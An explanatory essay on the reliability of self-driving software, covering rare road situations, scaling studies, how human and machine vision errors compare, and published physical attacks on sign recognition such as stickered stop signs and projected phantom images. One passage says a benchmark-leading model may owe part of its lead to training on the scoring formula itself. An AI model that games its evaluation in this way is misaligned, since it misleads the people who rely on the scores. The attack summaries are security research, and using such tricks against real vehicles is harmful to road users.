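| Distribution of surprises | Share removed by 100 fixes | Miles between surprises afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Flat: 10,000 types, each once in 100 million miles | 1% | 10,100 |
| Graded: 10,000 types, the second half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on | 53% | 21,000 |
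| Concentrated: 100 types 99 times each, and another 100 types once each, in 100 million miles | 99% | 1,000,000 |

The 100 fixes nearly solve the problem in the concentrated case, but in the flat case a passenger would never notice them.

If a computer driver met one surprise every 10,000 miles, it would have to get through about 9,100 of them for each one that led to a death to match the human death rate, even if it never caused a death in ordinary driving. This may be quite achievable, since many surprises end with the car stopped and nobody hurt.

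The number of types of rare situation depends on how far the driving software generalises as well as on what is on the roads, and this explains much of the disagreement about the long tail. Construction zones, for example, have many layouts, such as a row of cones, a worker with a flag or a lane shifted onto the shoulder. They are a single type if software that learns one layout can handle the rest, but hundreds if it has to learn each layout separately. So although known robotaxi failures cluster under a few headings, which suggests a concentrated distribution, there may be many more types than headings.

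Waymo has roughly measured how much driving is unusual. For *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the company searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for difficult situations. An automatic filter picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of what it found, leaving about 0.03% of the total, or one mile in 3,000. The categories include cyclists losing control, vehicles cutting in, emergency vehicles blocking the road, and animals or furniture in the lane.

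Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet about four such miles in that time. Many of these situations would not surprise a competent driver. The filter also relied heavily on the labels that Waymo's software had given to objects and their movements, so it could have missed situations in which the software failed to detect the object, which may be the most important ones.

### What each nine costs

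Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, calls progress in this field a "march of nines". In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a demonstration working 90% of the time is only the first nine, and that each further nine (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) takes about the same amount of work. He had taken a seemingly perfect ride in a Waymo prototype around 2014 and thought the product was close to ready. He estimated that the team at Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

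The flat distribution produces this rule if we assume that a computer driver learns a type perfectly after meeting it once. After m miles, the expected share of types it has not yet met is

unseen share = e^(−m / 100 million)

After 100 million miles, 37% of the types of rare situation are still unseen. The unseen share falls to 10% after 230 million miles and to 1% after 460 million, and each further tenfold reduction takes another 230 million.

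Gaining a nine takes many more miles when the types are rarer. Suppose there are 100,000 types and the car meets each of them once in a billion miles. It still starts with one surprise every 10,000 miles, so counting surprises wouldn't distinguish the two cases at first. After 300 million miles, about what Waymo has driven, a fleet facing the original 10,000 types would have only 5% of them still to meet and would be surprised every 200,000 miles. A fleet facing the 100,000 rarer types would still have 74% to meet and would be surprised every 13,500 miles.

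Karpathy's rule is better evidence that an impressive demonstration is a poor guide to how much work remains than it is for a forecast of when that work will end. Going from 99.9% to the human figure would take seven more nines, or 12 to 18 years at Tesla's pace. But Karpathy did not say what his nines measured, and the human figure depends on Vance's guess of 100 decisions per mile. Karpathy's experience was also with Tesla's software, and he said in the interview that he did not know the specifics of Waymo's.

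### Edge cases

Engineers often call a rare or unusual situation an edge case. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, objects to companies using the term as an excuse, as if rare situations were unimportant. He compares collecting driving data to learning about a lottery from a million tickets, which would probably not include the most important outcome, a jackpot. He estimates that a driver who bought three Powerball tickets for every mile driven would be about as likely to win the jackpot as to die in a crash.

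Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, however common it is on the road. Heavy parkas are an edge case for software trained only in summer. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones.

An edge case can also be a new combination of familiar things. Suppose a person has a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the right action depends on whether the pole is fixed or held. Just 100 familiar elements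 can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, though most of them would not require special behaviour.

Koopman goes too far when he adds that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by a computer driver is an edge case by definition. That definition would make it impossible to test whether edge cases cause most mistakes. He also overlooks errors that no amount of training can remove, such as failing to see a child who is completely hidden behind a van.

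Koopman's more useful warning is that training on examples of a failure does not always fix it. He cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning is responsible, because engineers cannot easily tell which examples will change a behaviour that a network has already learned. If he is right, the assumption that a car learns each type of rare situation after one encounter is much too optimistic.

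### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the conditions it meets on the road. It can make unchanged software perform worse. Suppose a program is wrong 0.01% of the time in familiar scenes and 20% of the time in unfamiliar ones. If 0.03% of the scenes in a test are unfamiliar, its error rate is about 0.016%. In a new city where 1% of scenes are unfamiliar, the same program is wrong 0.21% of the time, or about 13 times as often. A good test score in Phoenix is therefore only limited evidence of how well a program will perform in Boston in January.

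Koopman distinguishes gaps within the training data from points far outside it. Software trained on dry and rainy days might encounter a road still damp after rain, which lies between the two conditions, or a frozen road, which is unlike either.

The frozen road is a good example of how software can be confidently wrong. Imagine a simple program that decides whether a road is wet or dry from how shiny it looks. It calculates a score s and converts the score into a probability that the road is wet:

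p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If the training examples had scores between −2 and 2, the program never gave "wet" a probability above 88% during training. A sheet of ice is shinier than any of the examples and might score 10. The program would then report a 99.995% probability that the road is wet, so its confidence rises as the road gets less like the training data. It has only two categories, whose probabilities must add up to 100%, so it cannot report that the road is neither.

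Modern networks are far more complicated than this, and engineers can train them to flag unfamiliar inputs. But training corrects a network's confidence only where engineers have examples to train it on, and Koopman writes that overconfidence on edge cases is still far from solved.

People can use general knowledge to handle situations they haven't met before. Koopman describes seeing a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, with an apparently clear gap between them. The scene seemed odd, so he slowed down. Then he realised that the dog was standing on its hind legs, because it was straining against a thin cable leash that he couldn't see. Some idea of how dogs stand, and what would make one stand differently, was enough, even without previous experience of driving between a dog and its owner.

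This is one success remembered by an expert, and people's general knowledge often fails them on the road. Every winter, drivers with plenty of common sense go too fast on ice. In Koopman's case, slowing down made him safe before he had worked out what was wrong. A computer driver could also slow down without understanding dogs, as long as it detected that the scene was unusual.

### Whether larger models generalise

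The best answer to the long-tail argument is that software doesn't have to learn situations one at a time. A model pretrained on images and text from the internet has probably been trained on examples of floods, parkas and loose dogs, even if no car in the fleet has recorded any. Simulation can add combinations that are too rare or too dangerous to stage on a real road. If a model can apply what it learned to driving, the number of situation types it has to learn separately might shrink from 10,000 to a few hundred. Koopman expects artificial training data to help with new combinations of familiar things, but not to be enough on its own.

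Waymo's long-tail dataset is one test of this idea. It contains 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long. For each segment, human raters scored three paths the car could take at a critical moment, with a maximum score of 10. They took off two points for a path that was unsafe, illegal or too slow to react, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A model uses the camera images to propose a path for the next five seconds. If this path is close to one of the rated paths, the model gets that path's score. If it is far from all of them, the score falls, but never below 4.

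The best score that Xu and colleagues report is 7.986, by Poutine, a model built on the pretrained language and vision model Qwen2.5. A small network with no language model scored 7.543, and AutoVLA, which is also built on Qwen2.5, scored only 7.556, so pretraining alone may not explain Poutine's lead. Poutine was also trained with the benchmark's scoring formula as the reward, so some of its lead may come from learning the raters' preferences.

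In a separate test on similar scenes, Waymo's researchers started with a simple pretrained model that scored 7.14 and improved it slightly. Training it on the long-tail segments raised the score to 7.22, adding more cameras raised it to 7.30, and generating several answers for each scene raised it to 7.39.

The score is also an average, which is what Vance complained about. A model that scored 10 in two-thirds of the scenes and 4 in the rest would average 8, about the same as Poutine. Raters treated 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path, so that model would fail in a third of the scenes. And because no score can fall below 4, a model could score the same for driving into a pedestrian as for turning right when it should have turned left. *HERMES* (2026) uses the same dataset, with extra labels for the rare situations, to test another model that combines vision and language, so its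 evidence also comes from a benchmark and not from the road.

Waymo's scaling study is more encouraging because it tested models in simulations where their decisions affected the situations they faced next. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers to train 84 models of different sizes to predict how cars, cyclists and pedestrians would move over the next 11 seconds. Versions of these models then drove in 30-second simulations, choosing a new action ten times a second while some of the simulated traffic responded. A run counted as a failure if the model caused a collision, or if it drove much further or much less far than the human driver had.

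Failures fell steadily as the researchers used more computing power for training. They describe the trend as a power law, in which multiplying the computing power by a fixed factor reduces failures by a fixed proportion. This rule is less favourable than Karpathy's. If ten times the computing power halved failures, for example, each extra nine would take about 2,000 times as much computing power as the one before.

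A curve that levels off at a constant fitted the results better than one that continues towards zero. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the limited dataset, overlapping training examples and simplified input caused the levelling off, though it might instead mean that traffic is partly unpredictable however large the model is. They also caution that they tested too narrow a range of computing power to establish a power law for the simulated driving.

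The models received the positions, speeds and sizes of objects that a perception system had already detected, rather than camera images. The study is therefore evidence about prediction and planning, and cannot show whether a larger model would recognise ice or a person in a yellow raincoat. The data covered 5.6 million miles, which in the flat example above would include only about 5% of the 10,000 types. Data on other vehicles could help, because the models also learned from the movements of vehicles that Waymo's cars had observed, and ten observed miles were as useful as two or three miles driven by Waymo's own drivers.

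Both studies show better scores, one on recorded scenes and the other in simulation, but neither measures surprises on public roads. Waymo's low crash rate is evidence that the complete system handles most situations without hurting anyone, but it doesn't show whether surprises have become rarer or whether larger models are the reason. Better evidence would be a count of new kinds of failure per million miles that kept falling as the cars entered unfamiliar cities.

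### Slowing down and asking for help

A computer driver may not need to understand every situation if it can recognise when it doesn't. Suppose it meets a situation it doesn't understand once every 10,000 miles, but recognises 99% of these in time to slow down, stop or request remote assistance. It would then miss only one every million miles, a hundredfold improvement that doesn't require it to learn any new situations.

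One commenter on Vance's post made a similar suggestion for handwritten digits: a program could answer "I don't know" for the most confusing 0.2% and become extremely reliable on the rest. Somebody replied that getting a network to do this meaningfully was still cutting-edge research, and a later commenter agreed that it would probably work for digits but doubted that it would for harder tasks. A car that declined to answer would also need human help. At 100 decisions per mile, a car that asked for help on one decision in 10,000 would ask every 100 miles, and a large fleet would need a large staff to answer.

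Koopman considers remote assistance essential to the safety of today's robotaxis, and regards the industry's reliance on it as an admission that engineers cannot train for every edge case. The car must first recognise that it needs help, which is difficult because its software tends to be overconfident in these situations. The remote worker must then understand the scene, including what happened before the call, and have enough time and control to resolve the problem. Remote workers also make mistakes. If a car requests help because it cannot identify the colour of a traffic light, and the worker wrongly answers that it is green, the car cannot be expected to notice the error in time.

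Requests for help can also arrive all at once, even if they are rare on an ordinary day. A power cut that darkens the traffic lights across a city could leave hundreds of cars needing help in the same few minutes. Even an available worker may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene. A car at 65 mph travels almost 600 metres in 20 seconds, so on a freeway it has to reach safety on its own before anyone can answer.

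## Laboratory comparisons of human and machine vision

Remote assistance is useful only if people can make sense of scenes that the software misreads. Researchers have shown people and machines the same images and recorded which ones each got wrong. Early results suggested that the two sets of errors had almost nothing in common. Part of that difference came from how researchers measured it, and some newer networks make errors a little more like people's.

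### How to compare errors

Two observers who each get 80% of the images right may fail on the same images or on completely different ones, so accuracy alone can't show whether they fail in the same way. How often they agree isn't enough either, because two accurate observers will both be right on most images by chance.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, solved this by borrowing Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between two raters. They call the result error consistency:

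κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of images on which the two observers are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share we would expect if their errors were unrelated. If their accuracies are p1 and p2, then

c_exp = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

Two observers who are each 80% accurate would, by chance, both be right on 64% of images and both be wrong on 4%, so their expected agreement, c_exp, is 68%. If they agree on 90% of images, κ is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. If they agree on 72%, κ is 0.04 / 0.32, or about 0.13. κ is 1 when they fail on exactly the same images and 0 when their errors are unrelated.

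*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers a more intuitive interpretation of κ, based on a model in which one observer copies the other's result on some images and answers independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ is the share of results copied, so a κ of 0.13 would result from copying 13% of them.

The measure counts a person and a network as agreeing when both are wrong, even if the person labels a dog a cat and the network labels it an oven.

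### People and the older networks

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard design for recognising images at the time. A CNN detects small patterns, such as edges, and combines them into larger ones. All of the networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs. The human observers saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair.

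Ten people took part in each of three experiments with unnatural images. They saw 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. If a cat's outline is filled with elephant skin, for example, "cat" counts as the correct answer. The comparison on ordinary photographs had only two participants.

On the cue-conflict images, κ was 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, did no worse, at 0.08. The networks were far more consistent with each other than people were. For example, κ was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modeled on the brain. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and CNNs very likely use different strategies.

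But κ could not have been much higher in this experiment, because the accuracies were so far apart. People gave the shape as their answer on about 78% of the cue-conflict images, and ResNet-50 did so on 18%. Even if people had been right on every image ResNet-50 got right, they would have agreed with it on only 40% of images. They would agree on 32% by chance, so the highest possible κ was 0.08 / 0.68, or about 0.12. The measured κ of 0.07 is more than half of that. On the line drawings, where people scored 87% and ResNet-50 scored 14%, the limit was about 0.05.

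Klein and colleagues make the general point that κ can never be high between observers whose accuracies differ substantially. The 2020 results show that people coped with these strange images and the networks mostly didn't, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a person and an equally accurate network would fail on the same images. Ordinary photographs were a fairer test because people and networks both scored about 96%, but the two people tested made too few errors to support much of a conclusion.

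### Texture and shortcuts

The most popular explanation for the difference was that networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) traces this explanation to a 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and others, who created the cue-conflict images for it and found that people usually classified them by shape and ImageNet-trained CNNs by texture. If this carried over to the road, a network might classify a van as a wall because it was wrapped in an advertisement with a photograph of a brick wall, while a person would still recognize the van.

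The usual score for this is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

In the 2020 comparison, a network with a shape bias of 21% had a κ of 0.07 with people, and one with a shape bias of 81% had a κ of 0.20. That fits the explanation, but a network that relies on shape also classifies more cue-conflict images correctly, which raises the highest possible κ. Some of the increase would therefore have occurred even if the network's remaining errors were no more like people's.

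Later work has challenged the texture explanation. The shape-bias score leaves out images for which a network names neither object, so a network that gave 8 shape answers, 2 texture answers and 990 others would score 80%. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds that the software used to make these images often copies parts of an object's outline along with its texture, so a "texture" answer may be a response to shape.

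Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, avoided the forced choice by removing shape, texture or colour from images and measuring how much accuracy fell for people and networks. They found that CNNs rely mainly on local shape (small pieces of outline) and that newer designs and training methods substantially reduce this reliance. If they are right, the older networks did use shape, but relied more on parts of an object's outline than on its overall form.

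Shortcut learning is a broader explanation. A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answers on the training data, and on test data of the same kind, but is not the rule the engineers wanted. For example, if nearly all the photographs of boats in a training set show them on water, a network can learn to identify boats by recognising water. It will then score well on similar photographs, so testing it on them won't reveal that it does badly with a boat on a trailer on the freeway.

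If shortcuts cause many of the errors, networks trained on the same data should fail on the same images even if their designs differ. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested this prediction in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). On line drawings, κ was 0.68 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have different designs but were both trained on ImageNet. It was only 0.10 between ResNet-50 and a network of the same design trained on ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of various artists. But on silhouettes the two values were 0.71 and 0.67, so changing the data made little difference.

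This supports the shortcut explanation but doesn't prove it. A network trained on repainted photographs probably also gets more of the strange images right, and the difference in accuracy would lower κ by itself.

The similarity between networks limits how well one can check another. Suppose a network misreads 5% of images and a second observer with the same error rate checks its answers. If their errors are unrelated, both fail on 0.25% of images. With a κ of 0.7, typical of the older networks, both fail on about 3.6%, so the second network catches little more than a quarter of the first one's errors. With a κ of 0.3, both fail on about 1.7%. An attentive person would therefore make a better check than a second network of the same kind.

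### Accuracy and human-like errors

Error consistency with people has risen since the first of these networks, but it has not risen reliably with accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 experiment is still the best evidence for this. It recorded 85,120 responses from 90 people to 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, blurred images and images with low contrast, and compared them with the responses of 52 models. These are six of the models in order of accuracy:

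| Model | Training images | Accuracy on altered images | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43% | 0.17 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 56% | 0.21 |
| BiT-M (ResNet-101x1) | 14 million | 67% | 0.25 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73% | 0.21 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.17 |

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images together with text from the web, made the most human-like errors of the 52 models. Noisy Student was the most accurate model and far more accurate than people, but its errors were no more human-like than AlexNet's, even though AlexNet got barely half as many images right.

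In five of the 17 sets, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred images, people were more accurate than the models, and a model's accuracy predicted its κ with people almost perfectly. In the other twelve, where the models tended to be more accurate than people, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

The limit on κ may also explain some of this. The limit rises as a model's accuracy approaches that of people, then falls as the model improves beyond them. Klein and colleagues warn that a model can look less human simply because it makes fewer errors. They recommend testing people on images hard enough that they get about half wrong, which removes the problem.

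Klein and colleagues also recalculated the 2021 results with confidence intervals. People were still clearly more consistent with each other than with any model. But models ranked next to each other had overlapping intervals, so much of the order in a table like the one above could be due to chance. Even with 400 images, the 95% interval for a single κ is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the whole gap between people and machines. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer.

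Newer tests still find a gap. *LAION-C* (2025) used new distorted images designed for models trained on much of the web, and found κ between people and models of 0.15 to 0.45. The upper end is higher than any of the 2021 averages, but the images were different. Only one person saw each image, so the experiment can't show how consistent two people would have been with each other.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2021 responses, sorting the images by how hard people had found them. CLIP and BLIP, which link images with text, made the most consistently human-like errors on both moderately hard and very hard images. CNNs did fairly well on moderately hard images, but their κ with people fell almost to zero on badly blurred or noisy ones. Vision transformers, a newer design that directly relates distant parts of an image, showed the reverse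 pattern. They were the least human-like on moderately hard images, although they were often the most accurate.

No model was nearly as consistent with people as people were with each other. But Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers who were both wrong gave the same wrong answer, which κ does not measure. On moderately hard images, several models came close to people on this measure, so when one of them failed on the same image as a person, it often made the same mistake.

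### Models that combine vision and language

CLIP and BLIP are several years old, and neither is a chatbot. Larger models that answer questions about images are now common, and some researchers want to use them for driving. The errors of these newer models are harder to summarise, because the models describe ordinary photographs well but fail on tasks that most people find easy.

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) examined whether models trained on both images and text recognize objects by shape or texture, and how much the wording of a prompt can change this. Training on images and text together tends to make models rely more on shape, though most still do so less than people. If a prompt can change which cue a model uses, the model may not have a single way of failing, whether humanlike or not.

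*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) covers a decade of models that describe scenes. Older models sometimes recognised the people in a picture but left them out of the description. Newer chat models rarely made this kind of error, but they can still misidentify objects. Google's Gemini, for example, mistook a lamp for a second gun.

The gap is much wider on tasks that require looking around an image step by step. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested three people and six leading models on 85 such questions, some of which involved counting the connected shapes in a picture. The people averaged 96.1%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Error consistency would be uninformative here, because at those accuracies κ between a person and GPT-5.5 could not exceed about 0.01.

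The exam tested general models on deliberately awkward puzzles. Drivers also have to look around, at mirrors and side streets for example, but a robotaxi can notice a cyclist without being able to count shapes. The exam is therefore less useful for judging robotaxis than for showing that a model good at mathematics and programming may still see poorly.

Asking the same model again is a poor way to catch its errors. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) had models list the objects in an image repeatedly and measured how consistent each object's result was, on a scale where 0 means every attempt is independent and 1 means the result never changes. The values were 0.60 to 0.98 for objects that were present and 0.23 to 0.93 for false reports. A model that missed an object once was therefore likely to miss it again.

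Having a model check its own draft did little better. On pictures of computer screens, the models confirmed true and false entries at almost the same rate, though self-checking helped two of the three models on another set of images. A different model was better at flagging errors because it only partly shared the first model's tendency to err. This is mildly encouraging for using one model to supervise another, since the older CNNs were so similar that adding a second one helped little.

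All of these attempts used the same image. The changing view from a moving car should make errors less persistent, though a misleading picture on the back of a truck would look much the same from one frame to the next.

### Images without one right answer

All of these comparisons judge answers against labels, and some labels are wrong. About 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing, are plainly wrong, according to work by Northcutt and others cited in the 2021 paper. Many other images have no single right label. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a screen and a mug, but ImageNet's standard scoring accepts only the object named in the label.

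The full ImageNet test is unfair to people in another way, because its 1,000 categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog. Most people can recognise a dog in any of those photographs but can't name its breed, so a low human score would reflect a lack of knowledge about dogs rather than poor eyesight. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used 16 everyday categories.

Wrong labels can also make two observers look more similar than they are. Suppose a person and a network each recognise 90% of images and their failures are unrelated, so κ should be 0. If 6% of the labels are wrong, and neither observer's answer ever matches a wrong label, both are marked wrong on all of those images and κ rises to about 0.35, roughly the value between two people on the cue-conflict images. The effect is probably much smaller with 16 broad categories, because mistaking one breed of dog for another no longer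 makes a label wrong. It matters more in comparisons that use the original 1,000 categories.

Label errors do not seem to explain why ordinary networks did worse on altered images. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. The new network did no better on altered images than the original, and its errors were not noticeably more like those of humans. CLIP's labels would have contained errors too, so the experiment did not test the effect of perfect labels.

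Newer benchmarks have the same problem on a smaller scale. *ORIC* (2025) tests whether models can recognise objects in places where they don't belong, and whether they wrongly report absent objects that would fit the scene. When people checked 300 of its questions, they found 6 faulty ones. Some used wrong labels from MSCOCO, an older collection of everyday photographs, and in others the objects fit their surroundings better than intended.

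A 2% error rate in a benchmark's labels hardly matters when models get a third of the questions wrong, but it matters a great deal when testing whether a system is 99.9% reliable, because most of the remaining "errors" could be mistakes in the labels. Such benchmarks can show large differences between people and machines, but they can't measure the reliability that driving requires.

### The same driving scenes

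Few experiments have given people and models the same driving scenes. In one that did, *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz (2026) took short sequences of frames from driving videos and asked seven multiple-choice questions about each. The questions covered the car's direction and speed, whether it was moving, accelerating or following another vehicle, whether there was a traffic light, and whether the road curved.

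The best of more than 25 models, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max, got 57% of the answers right, compared with an overall human score of 62.5%. Models were good at detecting stationary objects but much worse at judging motion. Giving them more than three or four frames brought no further improvement.

Five people who watched the frames as a short animation scored up to 65%. Three others saw the frames laid out in a grid, as the models did, and scored only 56%, slightly below the best model. Brusnicki and colleagues attribute the difference to the format, which is plausible because an animation shows motion directly. But the two groups were small and made up of different people, so the difference could also reflect who took part.

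All five people in the animation group had driving licences, and they presumably misjudge less than a third of what happens on the road, so the questions must be harder than driving or measure something else. Drivers have a speedometer and feel the car accelerate, but the participants had to decide from a few small frames whether a speed was "high" or "very high". The labels came from captions that someone else's software or staff had written, so some of the disagreement is probably about what the words mean.

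The scores also don't transfer easily to a robotaxi, which can measure speed with wheel sensors and radar instead of estimating it from a grid of photographs. The experiment didn't test hazard perception, such as noticing that a child may be following a ball that rolls into the road. It compared accuracies, which can't show whether people and models misjudged the same scenes.

The experiments on error consistency are even further from driving. They used still images, mostly of one object, and people saw each for a fifth of a second. Geirhos and colleagues set this limit to make the comparison with simple networks fair, but people may do better with a longer look. A computer driver has video, usually several kinds of sensor, and often a detailed map. Some of the distortions have counterparts on the road, since fog lowers contrast and a wet lens blurs the image, but others, such as giving a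 cat the skin of an elephant, do not.

The experiments also scored how images were named rather than how a driver would act, and a car can often act safely without naming an object correctly. They bear most directly on one of the three meanings of "different", which is whether machine errors have different triggers. They make it likely that software and people find partly different images hard, but they can't show how often this difference would change the decision of a car that also has lidar and radar.

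The choice of images can also create a difference between people and machines. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses experiments with tiny crops of photographs, each barely large enough to recognise. When researchers chose crops that people could barely recognise, making them slightly smaller reduced human recognition by 71 percentage points and machine recognition by only 14, which made it look as if people used some critical detail that machines ignored. When researchers instead chose crops that a machine could barely recognise, machine recognition fell fairly sharply and human recognition fell slightly.

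Videos of robotaxis in trouble are similarly selected. People share them because the software failed, so most will show scenes that a human driver would have handled. A collection of scenes in which human drivers had crashed would likewise make the software look better than it is.

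## Experiments with altered signs and images

Researchers can also create adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a machine misreads them but people usually do not. The alteration may be a faint pattern across a photograph or a few stickers on a road sign.

Altered images can reveal what a machine's decision depends on. If software reads a stop sign as "speed limit 45" after a change that people overlook or ignore, it must have been using something in the image that people do not use. Ordinary signs would not reveal this difference, because people and software would both read them correctly.

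### The stop sign with stickers

In the best-known experiment, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The stickers looked like graffiti, which drivers often see and rarely think about. A neural network classified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in photographs from all 15 positions tested, between 5 and 40 feet away. The researchers then filmed the sign with a smartphone from a car moving at up to 20 mph, and the network misclassified 84.8% of the frames they sampled. It classified the same kind of sign correctly every time without stickers.

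The network's confidence was often low. At one angle, it assigned a probability of 37% to the speed limit sign and 31% to the stop sign. A second network, tested with stickers designed for it, was wrong in 13 of 15 positions, often with more than 90% confidence.

Eykholt and colleagues had built both networks and knew their internal workings. They also cropped each picture by hand to match the images they had used to design the stickers. When they cropped less carefully, the stickers caused the intended misreading 70% of the time on one network and 60% on the other.

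A car first uses a detector to find the sign in a whole street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued that the stickers would not fool a detector. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version did fool one.

The security company McAfee also began with stop signs, but switched to speed-limit signs. Cars at the time did not brake for stop signs by themselves, so misreading one would not have changed how they drove. The Gradient's *Are Self-Driving Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?* argues that machine vision "can be fooled in ways that people are not", citing a speed-limit sign that software read as 85 mph instead of 35.

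### Projected and briefly displayed images

Other researchers projected fake signs instead of altering real ones. For *MobilBye* (2019), they mounted a projector on a drone and drove a Renault fitted with a Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera that shows the driver the speed limit. The device displayed 90 km/h on a city road with a limit of 30. It ignored 15 of the 21 unusual limits they projected, but it reported 71 as 70 and 88 as 80. A person would probably have found a limit of 71 km/h strange.

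In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested the Mobileye 630 and Tesla's Model X with depthless images of objects, which they call phantoms. When they projected an image of a pedestrian onto the road, Tesla's Autopilot braked.

In *Demo* (2021), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues describe adding a stop sign to half a second of a McDonald's commercial and playing the commercial on a 42-inch television standing in a campus road. Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. A sign shown for 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and an eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*. A driver could easily miss an image that brief.

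The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could not have detected a projected image of a pedestrian. Nassi and colleagues believe Tesla chose to be "better safe than sorry" and trust the camera alone. That would fit the braking rule, since a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Nassi warned that a car that ignored everything its other sensors didn't confirm would probably have some accidents.

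Charlie Miller, then in charge of vehicle security at Cruise, replied that lidar would have defeated these attacks because it measures distance and is unaffected by the picture on a billboard. The Ben-Gurion team had not tested a car with lidar. Miller's argument is convincing for the projected pedestrian, since lidar would measure only flat road. It is weaker for the stop sign, because a real stop sign is also flat and its colour and lettering convey its meaning. Lidar also helps only if the software relies on it, and in the 2023 bus crash Cruise's own software rejected correct lidar data.

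The camera image alone may have been enough to tell phantoms from real objects. Nassi and colleagues trained four small networks to assess an object's light, context, surface and depth, and combined their outputs. In their tests, this system had a true-positive rate of 99.4% with no false positives. Better software therefore seems able to remove these errors, at least for phantoms like those they tested.

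### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-reading system. For several years, researchers tested commercial products one model at a time, so nobody knew how far such results applied to other cars.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign from software, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and used each method with two publicly available networks to design six altered versions of each sign. They drove each car past the signs three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure and checked whether the dashboard displayed the sign when it should.

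| Car | Signs it can display | Remembers a sign after 60 seconds out of view | Altered signs it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop and speed limit | Yes | 2 of 12 |
| C3 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | Speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original researchers tested their methods on networks other than the ones they had designed them for. But the two stop signs that fooled C2 did so on every run. One was made with a method that had worked less than 20% of the time in its inventors' tests, so a product can also be more vulnerable than a laboratory network.

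Wang and colleagues suggest that the low overall rate may be due to the memory listed in the table. Once these cars have detected a sign, they remember its type and location until they have driven past it. An alteration that hides a sign must therefore work at every moment when the car could detect it. If it works with probability s at each of n independent moments, the chances are

hiding a real sign = sⁿ

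creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

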